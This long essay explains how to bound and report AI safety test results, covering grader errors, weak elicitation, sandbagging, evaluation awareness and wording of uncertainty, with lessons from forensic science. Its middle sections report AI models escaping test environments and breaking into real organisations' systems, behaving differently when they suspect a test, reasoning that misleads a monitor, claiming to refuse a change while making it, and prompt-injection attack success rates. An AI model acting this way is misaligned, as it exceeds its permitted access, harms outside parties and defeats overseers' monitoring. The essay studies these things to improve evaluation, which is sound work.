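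Relabelling only the disagreements favours the grader, because it can remove apparent errors but cannot reveal errors that the grader and the first expert both made. The two had agreed that 330 responses were harmless. If 16 of these, about 5%, were really jailbreaks, the miss rate would return to 28%. Evaluators can check for shared errors by mixing a random sample of the agreements into the blind relabelling.

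### Putting the uncertainty into the interval

A correction based on few labels adds uncertainty of its own. If the evaluators label *m*₁ violations and *m*₀ clean runs, and the grader reads *n* runs, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *t*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)².

The three terms in the square brackets come from the test runs, the labelled clean runs and the labelled violations. Suppose the grader flags 30 of 600 independent runs, catches 45 of 50 known violations and correctly passes 98 of 100 clean runs. The corrected rate is 3.4%. Treating the grader's error rates as exact gives an interval of 1.4% to 5.4%, while including all three terms gives 0% to about 7%. The clean runs account for most of the extra width, which is why Lee and colleagues recommend labelling so many.

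Simulation gives similar results without a formula and can handle outputs that come in groups. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a grader compared comments by different reviewers of the same scientific papers. The researchers resampled the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new error rates from the labelled counts and correcting the result. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, also drew error rates at random, but notes that each draw applied the same rates to every group of responses. An interval built this way would be misleading if the grader made more mistakes on some models than on others.

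Prediction-powered inference is an alternative to Rogan and Gladen's formula. It starts with the share of all runs that the grader flags, then adds the human rate minus the grader's rate on the runs that people labelled. Suppose the grader flags 5% of all runs. In a random sample labelled by people, the grader flags 3% and people find violations in 4%. The estimate is then 6%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the grader less weight when its verdicts are less informative. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, although by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

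I would choose the method based on where the labels come from. Prediction-powered inference suits labels from a random sample of the tested model's own runs, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than Rogan and Gladen's formula. But Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if violations are more common in the labelled sample than in the test, as they are when evaluators add violations from planted models. Rogan and Gladen's formula is still valid in that case, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in the labelled sample and the test.

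Sometimes it is better to leave the grader out and rely on human labels alone. Suppose the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and the human-labelled runs are a random sample. Lee and colleagues' results imply that, even if the grader reads unlimited runs, the corrected estimate is more precise than the human labels alone only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. For a true rate of 1%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 99%. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers, was accurate enough.

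### Errors planted in clinical agents' work

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured how often graders missed errors by planting known ones in records of AI agents looking up results and ordering drugs and tests in a simulated hospital system. Ghafouri took 193 records that had passed two automatic checks and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a tenfold overdose or an order for the wrong patient. Six open models graded the originals and the copies separately.

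Graders who saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records, and flagged the faulty copies no more often. Most of the planted errors left the final answer unchanged, so these graders could not see them. With the full record, including the hospital system's responses, they caught 71% to 96% of the errors and wrongly flagged 1% to 14% of the correct records.

The average for the six graders was 84%, but it varied widely with the type of error.

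| Planted error | Share caught with the full record |
|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 99% |
| Wrong patient | 98% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 95% |
| Action reported but never taken | 80% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 78% |
| Value misreported | 49% |

A grader's sensitivity therefore depends on the mix of violations in the labelled sample. If most of the 50 violations in the invented test were obvious, and the new model's violations were as hard to catch as misreported values, the bound would be 2.8% instead of 1.5%.

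Some misses were failures of judgement. In 9 of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the grader's explanation acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the hospital record. Showing graders the agent's reasoning made them worse at catching misreported values. This is another reason to give graders the logs, as with the agents that said they were refusing to make the change while making it.

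Using several graders helped little, because they tended to miss the same errors. Sensitivity minus the false alarm rate was 0.81 for the best single grader and about 0.85 for all six together. Adding a rule-based program helped more. The program alone caught 71% of the errors and a majority vote of the graders caught 87%, but together they caught 97%. The program found all 38 skipped laboratory checks, all of which the benchmark's own grader had accepted.

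### When the standard itself changes

All these corrections assume that evaluators know what counts as a violation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, show how much results depend on that definition. They studied three commercial AI scribes, which write a clinical note from a doctor's conversation with a patient. A language model searched 565 notes and proposed thousands of possible errors. A panel of models then reviewed the more important ones, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject. By this strict standard, 31% of the notes contained an error.

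The researchers then had 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 of the notes, reviewed again under a lenient instruction. The reviewer was to keep anything, however minor, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
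| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the same reviewing model and evidence, changing the instruction raised the share of notes judged to contain an error from 28% to 97%. Changing the reviewing model under the strict instruction doubled that share. A confidence interval on any of these figures would not account for either effect.

Two clinicians reviewed separate samples without knowing the panel's verdicts. They upheld 32 of the 33 errors that the panel had accepted, but judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine. This suggests that the strict count is too low by clinicians' standards, although the 13 came from the rejected errors that the panel had rated most important. Fox and colleagues treat neither the strict nor the lenient figure as the true rate.

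Correcting a grader with a labelled sample moves its results towards the labellers' standard, so the developer should publish the labellers' instructions as well as the grader's. In the invented test, a model might list the files in a forbidden folder without opening any. Suppose the labellers count this as a violation, which raises the number of known violations from 50 to 80, and the grader flags none of the 30 added runs. The grader's sensitivity then falls to 45 of 80, or 56%, and the bound rises from 1.5% to 2.5%.

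## Capabilities and behaviour the test may not have brought out

Correcting for violations the grader missed helps only if some of the 600 runs contained violations. A model can also pass because the test conditions didn't lead it to commit violations that it commits elsewhere. Neither more runs under the same conditions nor a better grader will reveal these violations.

### Incidents that pre-release tests did not predict

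In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an outsider's software. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that this caused no real-world harm.

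A model that misbehaves in 9 of every 43 runs under certain conditions has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through 30 independent runs under those conditions without misbehaving. Anthropic's behavioural audits include thousands of sessions, so they probably missed the behaviour because their scenarios lacked whatever triggered it.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and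 neither had noticed the intrusion.

That search relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. After finding it in August, Anthropic screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

External evaluators caught the AISI incident, but Anthropic found the other recent cases through its own retrospective search. Its September system card is therefore only partly right that external evaluators caught the recent cases and its internal evaluations did not. None of the cases came to light through the alignment tests Anthropic runs before a release. Anthropic acknowledges that this auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The auditing had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

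The same gap may have affected a decision about which model to release. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one practised on tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. The other version did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake. It later wrote 12 scenarios to provoke a model into interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, and a version trained on a broader set of obstacle tasks averaged about 2.8.

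### Weak elicitation

A capability test with poor tools can understate a model's ability, as GPT-4 Turbo's first test on software flaws did. Similarly, a test of a model's resistance to attack can overstate that resistance if the attacker is weak.

Anthropic published results for two versions of Gray Swan's automated prompt-injection attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan had trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks. The results are for models in thinking mode, without the extra safeguard that Anthropic normally adds.

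| Model | Earlier attacker: successful attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |

Sonnet 5's results are easier to compare across the two tests than Opus 5's, because an older model answered more than half of Opus 5's requests in the first test. Sonnet 5 withstood all 200 of the earlier attacker's attempts in each of 33 scenarios. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on that attacker's success rate was 1.5% in each scenario. This bound was correct for the earlier attacker but did not apply to the stronger one, which succeeded in at least 29 of the 33 scenarios.

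The higher figures aren't estimates of the risk in ordinary use either. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the test scenarios, and Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know their target in advance and may be detected if they try repeatedly.

A pass can also go out of date as elicitation improves. Anthropic checks its training environments for loopholes by having models look for them. It had checked some computer-use environments with older, less capable models and never repeated the check. When it audited them all during the training of Mythos 5.1, about half either rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. Anthropic has since found that weaker models can find more of these loopholes when given much more computing time and suitable prompts and tools, so the original check had missed some loopholes that those models could have found.

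### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, can let a dangerous model pass even a cautious statistical rule. Suppose again that a model is dangerous if it can solve 80% of certain tasks. A model that can solve 85% but deliberately fails a fifth of those scores 68%, or 34 out of 50. The upper bound on that score is 79%, just low enough to pass the strict rule, which requires an upper bound below 80%. On 1,000 tasks the model would still score 68%, but the upper bound would fall to 70%, making the wrong conclusion look more certain.

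Evaluators can check transcripts for signs of sandbagging. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had a grader model read 500 transcripts of a helpful-only version taking biology tests and 300 transcripts of hacking tests. The grader rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader would always notice sandbagging, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its rate of about 0.6% for the biology transcripts and 1% for the hacking ones.

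A check for sandbagging may miss it, because a deliberate failure can look like an honest one. In the first phase of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, investigators cleared one of the two planted sandbaggers. Anthropic describes its own check as "lightweight". The check would be more informative if Anthropic measured its sensitivity by giving the same grader transcripts from models known to sandbag.

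### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

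Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 measures how often the model acted on the possibility that it was being tested, rather than just considering it. An investigator model with access to the tested model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. Readers therefore can't use the 43% to correct the audit's results.

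A model can be aware that it is being tested without saying so in what it writes. Anthropic looked for this silent awareness in Mythos 5.1 with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a description in words. In one simulated conversation spanning many months, the model kept directing a user who had become heavily dependent on it towards friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool described the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Most of the transcripts in this analysis came from an early snapshot, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they can't show how common silent awareness is. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

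The same analysis found cases where the model seemed to recognise a test and still took the forbidden action. Anthropic later recreated one of the hacking incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Such violations shouldn't be dismissed on the grounds that the model knew nobody would get hurt, because Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation during the real incident, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment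 failure. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's study of its own incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

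A model that says it believes it is in a simulation can also mislead the grader. In the real incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Blind tests in a forensic laboratory

The examiners in the fingerprint and firearms studies knew that they were being studied. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, tests its analysts without telling them which cases are tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division prepares mock cases and slips them into the ordinary workload. The division's staff copy the police's packaging and paperwork, invent names and dates of birth, and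 choose real street addresses. For fingerprint cases they use their own prints, which they have entered in the local database under aliases.

Between 2015 and 2018 the division submitted 973 mock samples across six disciplines. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 of them, about 6%, as tests. This rate isn't directly comparable with AISI's 96%, since suspecting a test is easier than identifying one, but the laboratory was clearly much better at disguising its tests.

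*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 51 mock firearms cases. Two examiners agreed on each conclusion. The examiners made no false identifications in 143 comparisons of items from different guns, and no false eliminations in 386 comparisons of items from the same gun. If the comparisons were independent, the upper bounds on these error rates would be about 2.1% and 0.8%. The real bounds are higher, because the comparisons came from only 51 cases and 11 examiners.

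Examiners reached no conclusion on 74% of the different-gun pairs and 31% of the same-gun pairs. The laboratory counts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory when the evidence is poor. Most of the inconclusive answers were about bullets, and the laboratory had chosen some items to be difficult. A comparison with the study by Guyll and colleagues, whose examiners knew they were taking part, is fairer if it covers only cartridge cases.

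| Cartridge cases called inconclusive | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Guyll and colleagues, examiners knew | 59 of 911 (6.5%) | 323 of 900 (35.9%) |
| Neuman and colleagues, blind | 10 of 194 (5.2%) | 47 of 71 (66.2%) |

The Houston examiners were nearly twice as likely to avoid a conclusion when the guns differed. They may have been more cautious because they thought the cases were real, but the laboratory's practices or harder material could also explain the difference. A study that gives laboratories both open and blind samples is better evidence. Hundl and colleagues cite one from 1977 in which both false positives and false negatives were more common on the blind samples.

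AI developers have trouble copying this approach. Anthropic uses real internal sessions only sparingly as starting points for its audit scenarios, partly because a transcript that one model produced looks unnatural to another. Greater realism also has risks. Internet access makes a hacking test more realistic, but it also let Mythos 5 reach people outside the exercise. AISI no longer enables it by default.

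### The combined miss rate

A short formula combines the possible reasons for a miss. Let *p* be the rate per run at which a model misbehaves when the conditions are right, and *s* the grader's sensitivity. A run then produces a flag with probability *p* × *s*, and *n* independent runs produce no flags with probability (1 − *ps*)^*n*. Let *e* be the chance that the test's conditions can bring the behaviour out at all. The test catches the model only if they can and at least one run produces a flag, so

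miss rate = 1 − *e* × [1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*].

Suppose that *e* is 0.85, the model takes the forbidden shortcut in 0.5% of runs, the grader catches 90% of violations and the 600 runs are independent. The part in square brackets is then 0.933, and the miss rate is about 21%. Of that 21%, 15 percentage points come from the chance that the test conditions cannot bring the behaviour out, and about 6 come from chance and the grader. A perfect grader would lower the miss rate only to 19%.

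| Value of *e* | Miss rate with 600 runs | Miss rate with 6,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.85 | 21% | 15% |
| 0.70 | 35% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 53% | 50% |

Adding runs can't bring the miss rate below 1 − *e*. If *e* is less than 0.95, no number of runs will catch 95% of misbehaving models.

The miss rate is higher when runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results. With the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, the 600 runs are equivalent to about 214 independent ones, which raises the miss rate from 21% to about 47%. Running each of the 60 scenarios ten times as often would lower it only to about 38%, while using ten times as many scenarios would lower it to 15%. New scenarios may also raise *e*, because they add new conditions.

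The formula treats *e* as all or nothing, assuming that the test can bring the behaviour out either at the full rate or not at all. If a model is merely more careful when it suspects a test, a lower *p* represents it better. The formula also assumes that the grader's misses are independent. If the grader can't recognise one kind of violation, it will miss that kind in every run, and *e* should include that possibility.

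### Where a value for *e* comes from

The 600 clean runs can't determine *e*, because a model that never misbehaves and one that misbehaves only outside the test's conditions would produce the same results. The planted models provide some evidence. If they take the shortcut in about 5% of runs when the conditions are right, chance and independent grading errors would almost never hide such a model for 600 runs, so the three misses out of 20 must have a systematic cause. The detection rate of 17 in 20, or 0.85, is then an estimate of *e* for the planted models. Using it in the formula assumes that the same value applies to a model that takes the shortcut one-tenth as often.

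The 85% detection rate for the planted models already includes *e*, *p* and *s*, so a developer who wants the miss rate for similar models should use the measured 15% without adjustment.

Using the planted models' value of *e* for the new model is a judgement. The 95% interval for the planted models' miss rate, 3% to 38%, corresponds to values of *e* between about 0.62 and 0.97. With 600 independent runs, these values give a combined miss rate between about 10% and 42%. If the new model recognises tests more often than the planted models did, its *e* may be below 0.62.

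A list of the test's blind spots helps readers make their own judgement. Anthropic publishes one for its automated behavioural audit, which puts each model through about 4,100 sessions:

- simulated scenarios differ from real use;
- flaws in the simulated computers can reveal the test;
- very long tasks get limited coverage;
- the investigator model plays the part of any other agents, so their interactions may be unrealistic;
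- most sessions are in English;
- the audit doesn't look for subtle misbehaviour after a jailbreak;
- it has too few tasks that are impossible without breaking the rules.

Two of these gaps match the hacking incidents, in which runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours and several models couldn't reach their intended targets. Anthropic wrote the list after the incidents, so the match doesn't show that the company would have predicted them.

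Before publication, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. The model replied that the list left out some known gaps, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic answered that no feasible number of sessions could measure behaviour that rare, which it considers an inherent limit of behavioural testing. The distinction is reasonable, since a very low *p* and a low *e* call for different remedies, but readers need to know about both to understand what the audit could have missed.

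### What to report without the formula

A developer who doesn't want to put a number on *e* can still publish the evidence behind it. For elicitation, that means describing the prompts, tools, training and hours of work, and giving the score before and after each improvement. If the last round of work raised the score from 40% to 55%, more work would probably raise it again, and a threshold of 60% leaves too little margin. If several different approaches all stopped near 40%, the result is more convincing, though a sandbagging model could produce the same pattern.

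To account for evaluation awareness, the developer can split the results by whether the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested. If the model in the invented test did so in 96% of runs, only 24 of the 600 runs would be free of voiced suspicion. Even if those 24 were independent, the upper bound on their violation rate would be about 12%, compared with 0.5% for 600 independent runs. The split is imperfect because a model may suspect a test without saying so, and because the scenarios that raise no suspicion may also offer less temptation. The developer should still count violations in runs where the model voiced suspicion.

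Later incidents can reveal that earlier passing results were wrong. While testing Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners caught it reading files outside its test environment in one of thousands of trials. The partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test without anyone noticing. Anthropic considers the incident minor. The partner then closed the loophole before testing Opus 5, so that model had no opportunity to do the same, and its clean record doesn't show whether it would have.

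A developer can keep a running count of models that passed a test and were later caught misbehaving. If a test has correctly flagged four misbehaving models, and a fifth that passed is later caught misbehaving in the same way, the test has missed one of five known cases. The true miss rate may be higher, because other misbehaving models may have passed and not yet been discovered.

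## Writing the statement so that readers understand it

The developer in the running example now has an upper bound, two measured miss rates and a list of conditions the test did not cover. Most readers will see only a few sentences about them. Psychologists have tested how people read such sentences, mostly with economic statistics, climate forecasts, medical risks and fingerprint evidence. None of the experiments described here used an AI safety report, so applying their results to one takes some judgement.

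### The cost of admitting uncertainty

Developers may worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for official statistics, giving the uncertainty as a number reduces trust only slightly. The researchers ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in all. In the first, people read about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the central figure. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

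Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The range barely affected trust in the people behind the number (0.03), and the warning had a small effect (0.21). The researchers then varied a live story on the BBC News website and questioned 1,531 readers. Those who saw the unemployment rate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% found it slightly less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with Covid statistics and 10,519 people.

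Readers should trust a number slightly less when it is uncertain, so a drop of 0.15 is no reason to hide the range. The verbal warning may reduce trust more because readers can't tell from it how large the problem is. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. Readers may also judge a company with a product to sell less generously than a statistics office.

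Van der Bles and colleagues found that adding "estimated" before a number did not make people think it any less certain, so the word does little to disclose uncertainty. Halving or doubling the width of the range given with the number also hardly changed how uncertain people thought it was, probably because they had no way to tell whether a range of that size was wide. A reader who sees an upper bound of 1.8% will have the same difficulty unless the developer also gives the threshold it had in mind.

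### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives each of its probability terms a fixed meaning. For example, "very unlikely" means a probability below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 people sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them altered, and asked what probability the authors had in mind. When the sentences contained no numbers, the median answer for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely".

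About half of the people who saw no numbers in the text could click a button to open the IPCC's table of definitions, but this helped only slightly. Putting the range in the sentence itself helped more, lowering the median reading of "very unlikely" to 17%, which is still above the IPCC's limit. Some sentences contained double negatives, which might have confused people, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. In later surveys in 24 countries, people's readings were again shifted towards 50%.

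Misreadings can be much larger for rare events. The European Commission's guidelines for drug labels define a "rare" side effect as one with a probability of 0.01% to 0.1%. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies and found that lay people took the word to mean about 10% on average, a hundred times the top of the official range. The figure depends partly on how researchers ask. In one study that offered only answers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, 58% of the women chose 1 in 10,000. In 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences researchers had measured, most people wanted numbers, either alone or with words.

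Experts disagree about these words too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. A forecaster may consider even a 10% chance of an avalanche high because the consequences are serious. Official scales also differ. The US intelligence scale tested in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) defines "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%, so a reader who knows the IPCC's scale could still misread an intelligence report.

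The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that research on this subject uniformly criticises using words alone to express uncertainty. In one part of its September 2026 system card, Anthropic does better by describing "rare" and "very rare" cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, then adding that they made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A reader who saw only "rare" and took it to mean 10% would overestimate the rate at least a thousandfold. The percentage would be more useful with the total number of monitored completions, since 0.01% of 10 million, for example, would be 1,000 cases.

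### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

AI developers often summarise their largest risks in words alone. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues) described the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words in February 2026. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) kept the label "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview but called the risk higher than before. In August the label became "low".

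A reader can infer that Anthropic had become less reassured, but not how large it thought the risk was. "Very low" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and moving up one label could mean that the estimate had doubled or risen a hundredfold. The April update shows that Anthropic's estimate can also rise without the label changing.

Summaries can make the labels even less precise. The table at the front of the February report rates three risks "very low", adding "but not negligible" for two of them. It rates the fourth, from novel chemical and biological weapons, as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The sentence below the table calls all four risks "low".

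Anthropic explains that it raised the label in August because the hacking incidents had made it less certain, and that it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower label. Readers could also easily mistake the change for a finding that the models had become more dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk, citing the incidents, but did not mention Anthropic's belief about the lower label.

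Both accounts can be right if the label describes the overall risk, including the chance that Anthropic's argument is wrong. As an invented example, suppose the risk is 0.1% if the argument holds and 5% if it fails. With a 2% chance that it fails, the overall risk is about 0.2%. If new incidents raise that chance to 10%, the overall risk triples to about 0.6%, although the argument has not changed. Mowshowitz similarly writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would choose "low" because of this kind of uncertainty even if he broadly accepted all of Anthropic's claims.

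A developer could publish the three parts of that calculation separately, so that readers could see which one had changed. If the probability is uncertain, a wide range, such as 0.1% to 3%, can express that doubt. Unlike words, it also prevents one reader from assuming 1 in 100,000 while another assumes 1 in 3. The usual objection to numbers is that nobody can measure such probabilities and that a figure like 0.6% suggests a precision that doesn't exist, which is partly why the IPCC chose words.

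### Percentages of the wrong group

A sentence can also mislead readers by applying a number to the wrong group. The National Institute of Justice does this with both the false negative rate and the 0.1% false positive rate from the 2011 fingerprint study. For the false positive rate, it writes that out of every 1,000 times examiners decided that two prints came from the same source, "they were wrong only once". But the 0.1% is a share of the non-matching pairs, not of the examiners' identifications.

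Ulery and colleagues report the second quantity separately, finding that 99.8% of identifications in their study were correct. Their percentages imply about 3,600 identifications, so the study's six false positives amount to between one and two per 1,000 identifications. The institute's sentence is therefore nearly right for this study, but only because of the mix of prints the researchers chose. The table below keeps the examiners' error rates from the study and varies the share of matching pairs.

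| Pairs that match | Identifications that are wrong | Exclusions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.9% |
| 59% (the study) | 0.2% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.03% | 43% |

In the first row, 10,000 comparisons would include 100 matching pairs, of which examiners would identify about 62. They would also wrongly identify about 15 of the 9,900 non-matching pairs as matches, so about 15 of their 77 identifications would be mistakes. Ulery and colleagues point out that the share of matching pairs varies widely in real work. It is much higher when police already suspect someone for other reasons than when a computer search supplies the candidates.

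Readers can misapply an AI test's miss rate in the same way. Starting the sentence with the group the rate applies to makes this harder: "Of 20 models trained to take the shortcut, the test missed 3."

### Counts that readers can combine

Counts also help people work out what a test result means. Psychologists call counts natural frequencies when they come from following one group of cases through a test, as in the table of 1,000 models at the start. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors problems about how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. The doctors were right 10% of the time when given probabilities and 46% of the time when given natural frequencies.

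Natural frequencies help, but most people still get the answer wrong. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs put the average success rate at 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. A developer should therefore do the calculation for its readers.

The table of 1,000 models already does this for the running example's error rates. The developer could publish it with both base rates, so readers can see how much the table's figures change with the base rate.

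### Averages and individuals in charts

Error bars on a chart can be harder to understand than they look because they can show two different things. They may show a confidence interval, which is how precisely researchers know an average, or a prediction interval, which is how widely individual results vary around it. Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman compared the two in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results* (2020). People who saw confidence intervals overestimated the effect of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it, compared with people who saw prediction intervals. They also underestimated how much individual results varied.

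The difference matters for trials that test whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Suppose 400 people with the model score 60 on average, 400 without it score 50, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20. The confidence intervals extend only 2 points either side of each average, so the groups look separate on a chart. But if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the model would outscore a randomly chosen person without it only 64% of the time.

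The average can also make a danger look smaller than it is. If serious harm requires a score of 90, about 2.3% of people would reach it without the model and 6.7% with it, nearly three times as many. A reader who saw only the 10-point difference in averages would not know this. The developer should plot individual results as well as the averages, and state how many people in each group reached the threshold.

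### What forensic examiners told juries

In 2015 the FBI reported on its review of past testimony about microscopic hair comparisons. Such a comparison can show that a hair could have come from a defendant, but not that it did. The reviewers found 268 trials in which prosecutors used this testimony against a defendant. In 257 of them, or 96%, the examiner made scientifically invalid statements.

Some examiners had claimed that a hair could have come from only one person. Others had invented a probability, or had cited the number of hairs they had examined in their careers as proof of their accuracy. That last argument uses the same reasoning as the fingerprint unit's error rate of one in 11 million. The review assessed what the examiners had told juries and did not establish how many of the hairs had come from the defendants.

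The Justice Department has since restricted what its examiners may claim. In 2016 it told them to stop using the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" unless a judge or the law required it. Rules it began issuing in 2018 forbid fingerprint examiners to call their method infallible, to claim a zero error rate or to offer the number of comparisons they have made as a direct measure of their accuracy. An AI developer could adopt the same rules with few changes. It would then not offer "thousands of test sessions" as a direct measure of accuracy, because that number doesn't show how often the evaluators would have missed a violation.

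Experiments with mock jurors suggest that readers respond more to information about errors than to the strength of the main claim. In *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, published in 2013, Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell varied how an examiner described a match, from a plain statement to a claim of near certainty. The wording made little difference to the mock jurors' views of the suspect's guilt, but they gave the evidence less weight when the examiner admitted that a mistake was possible.

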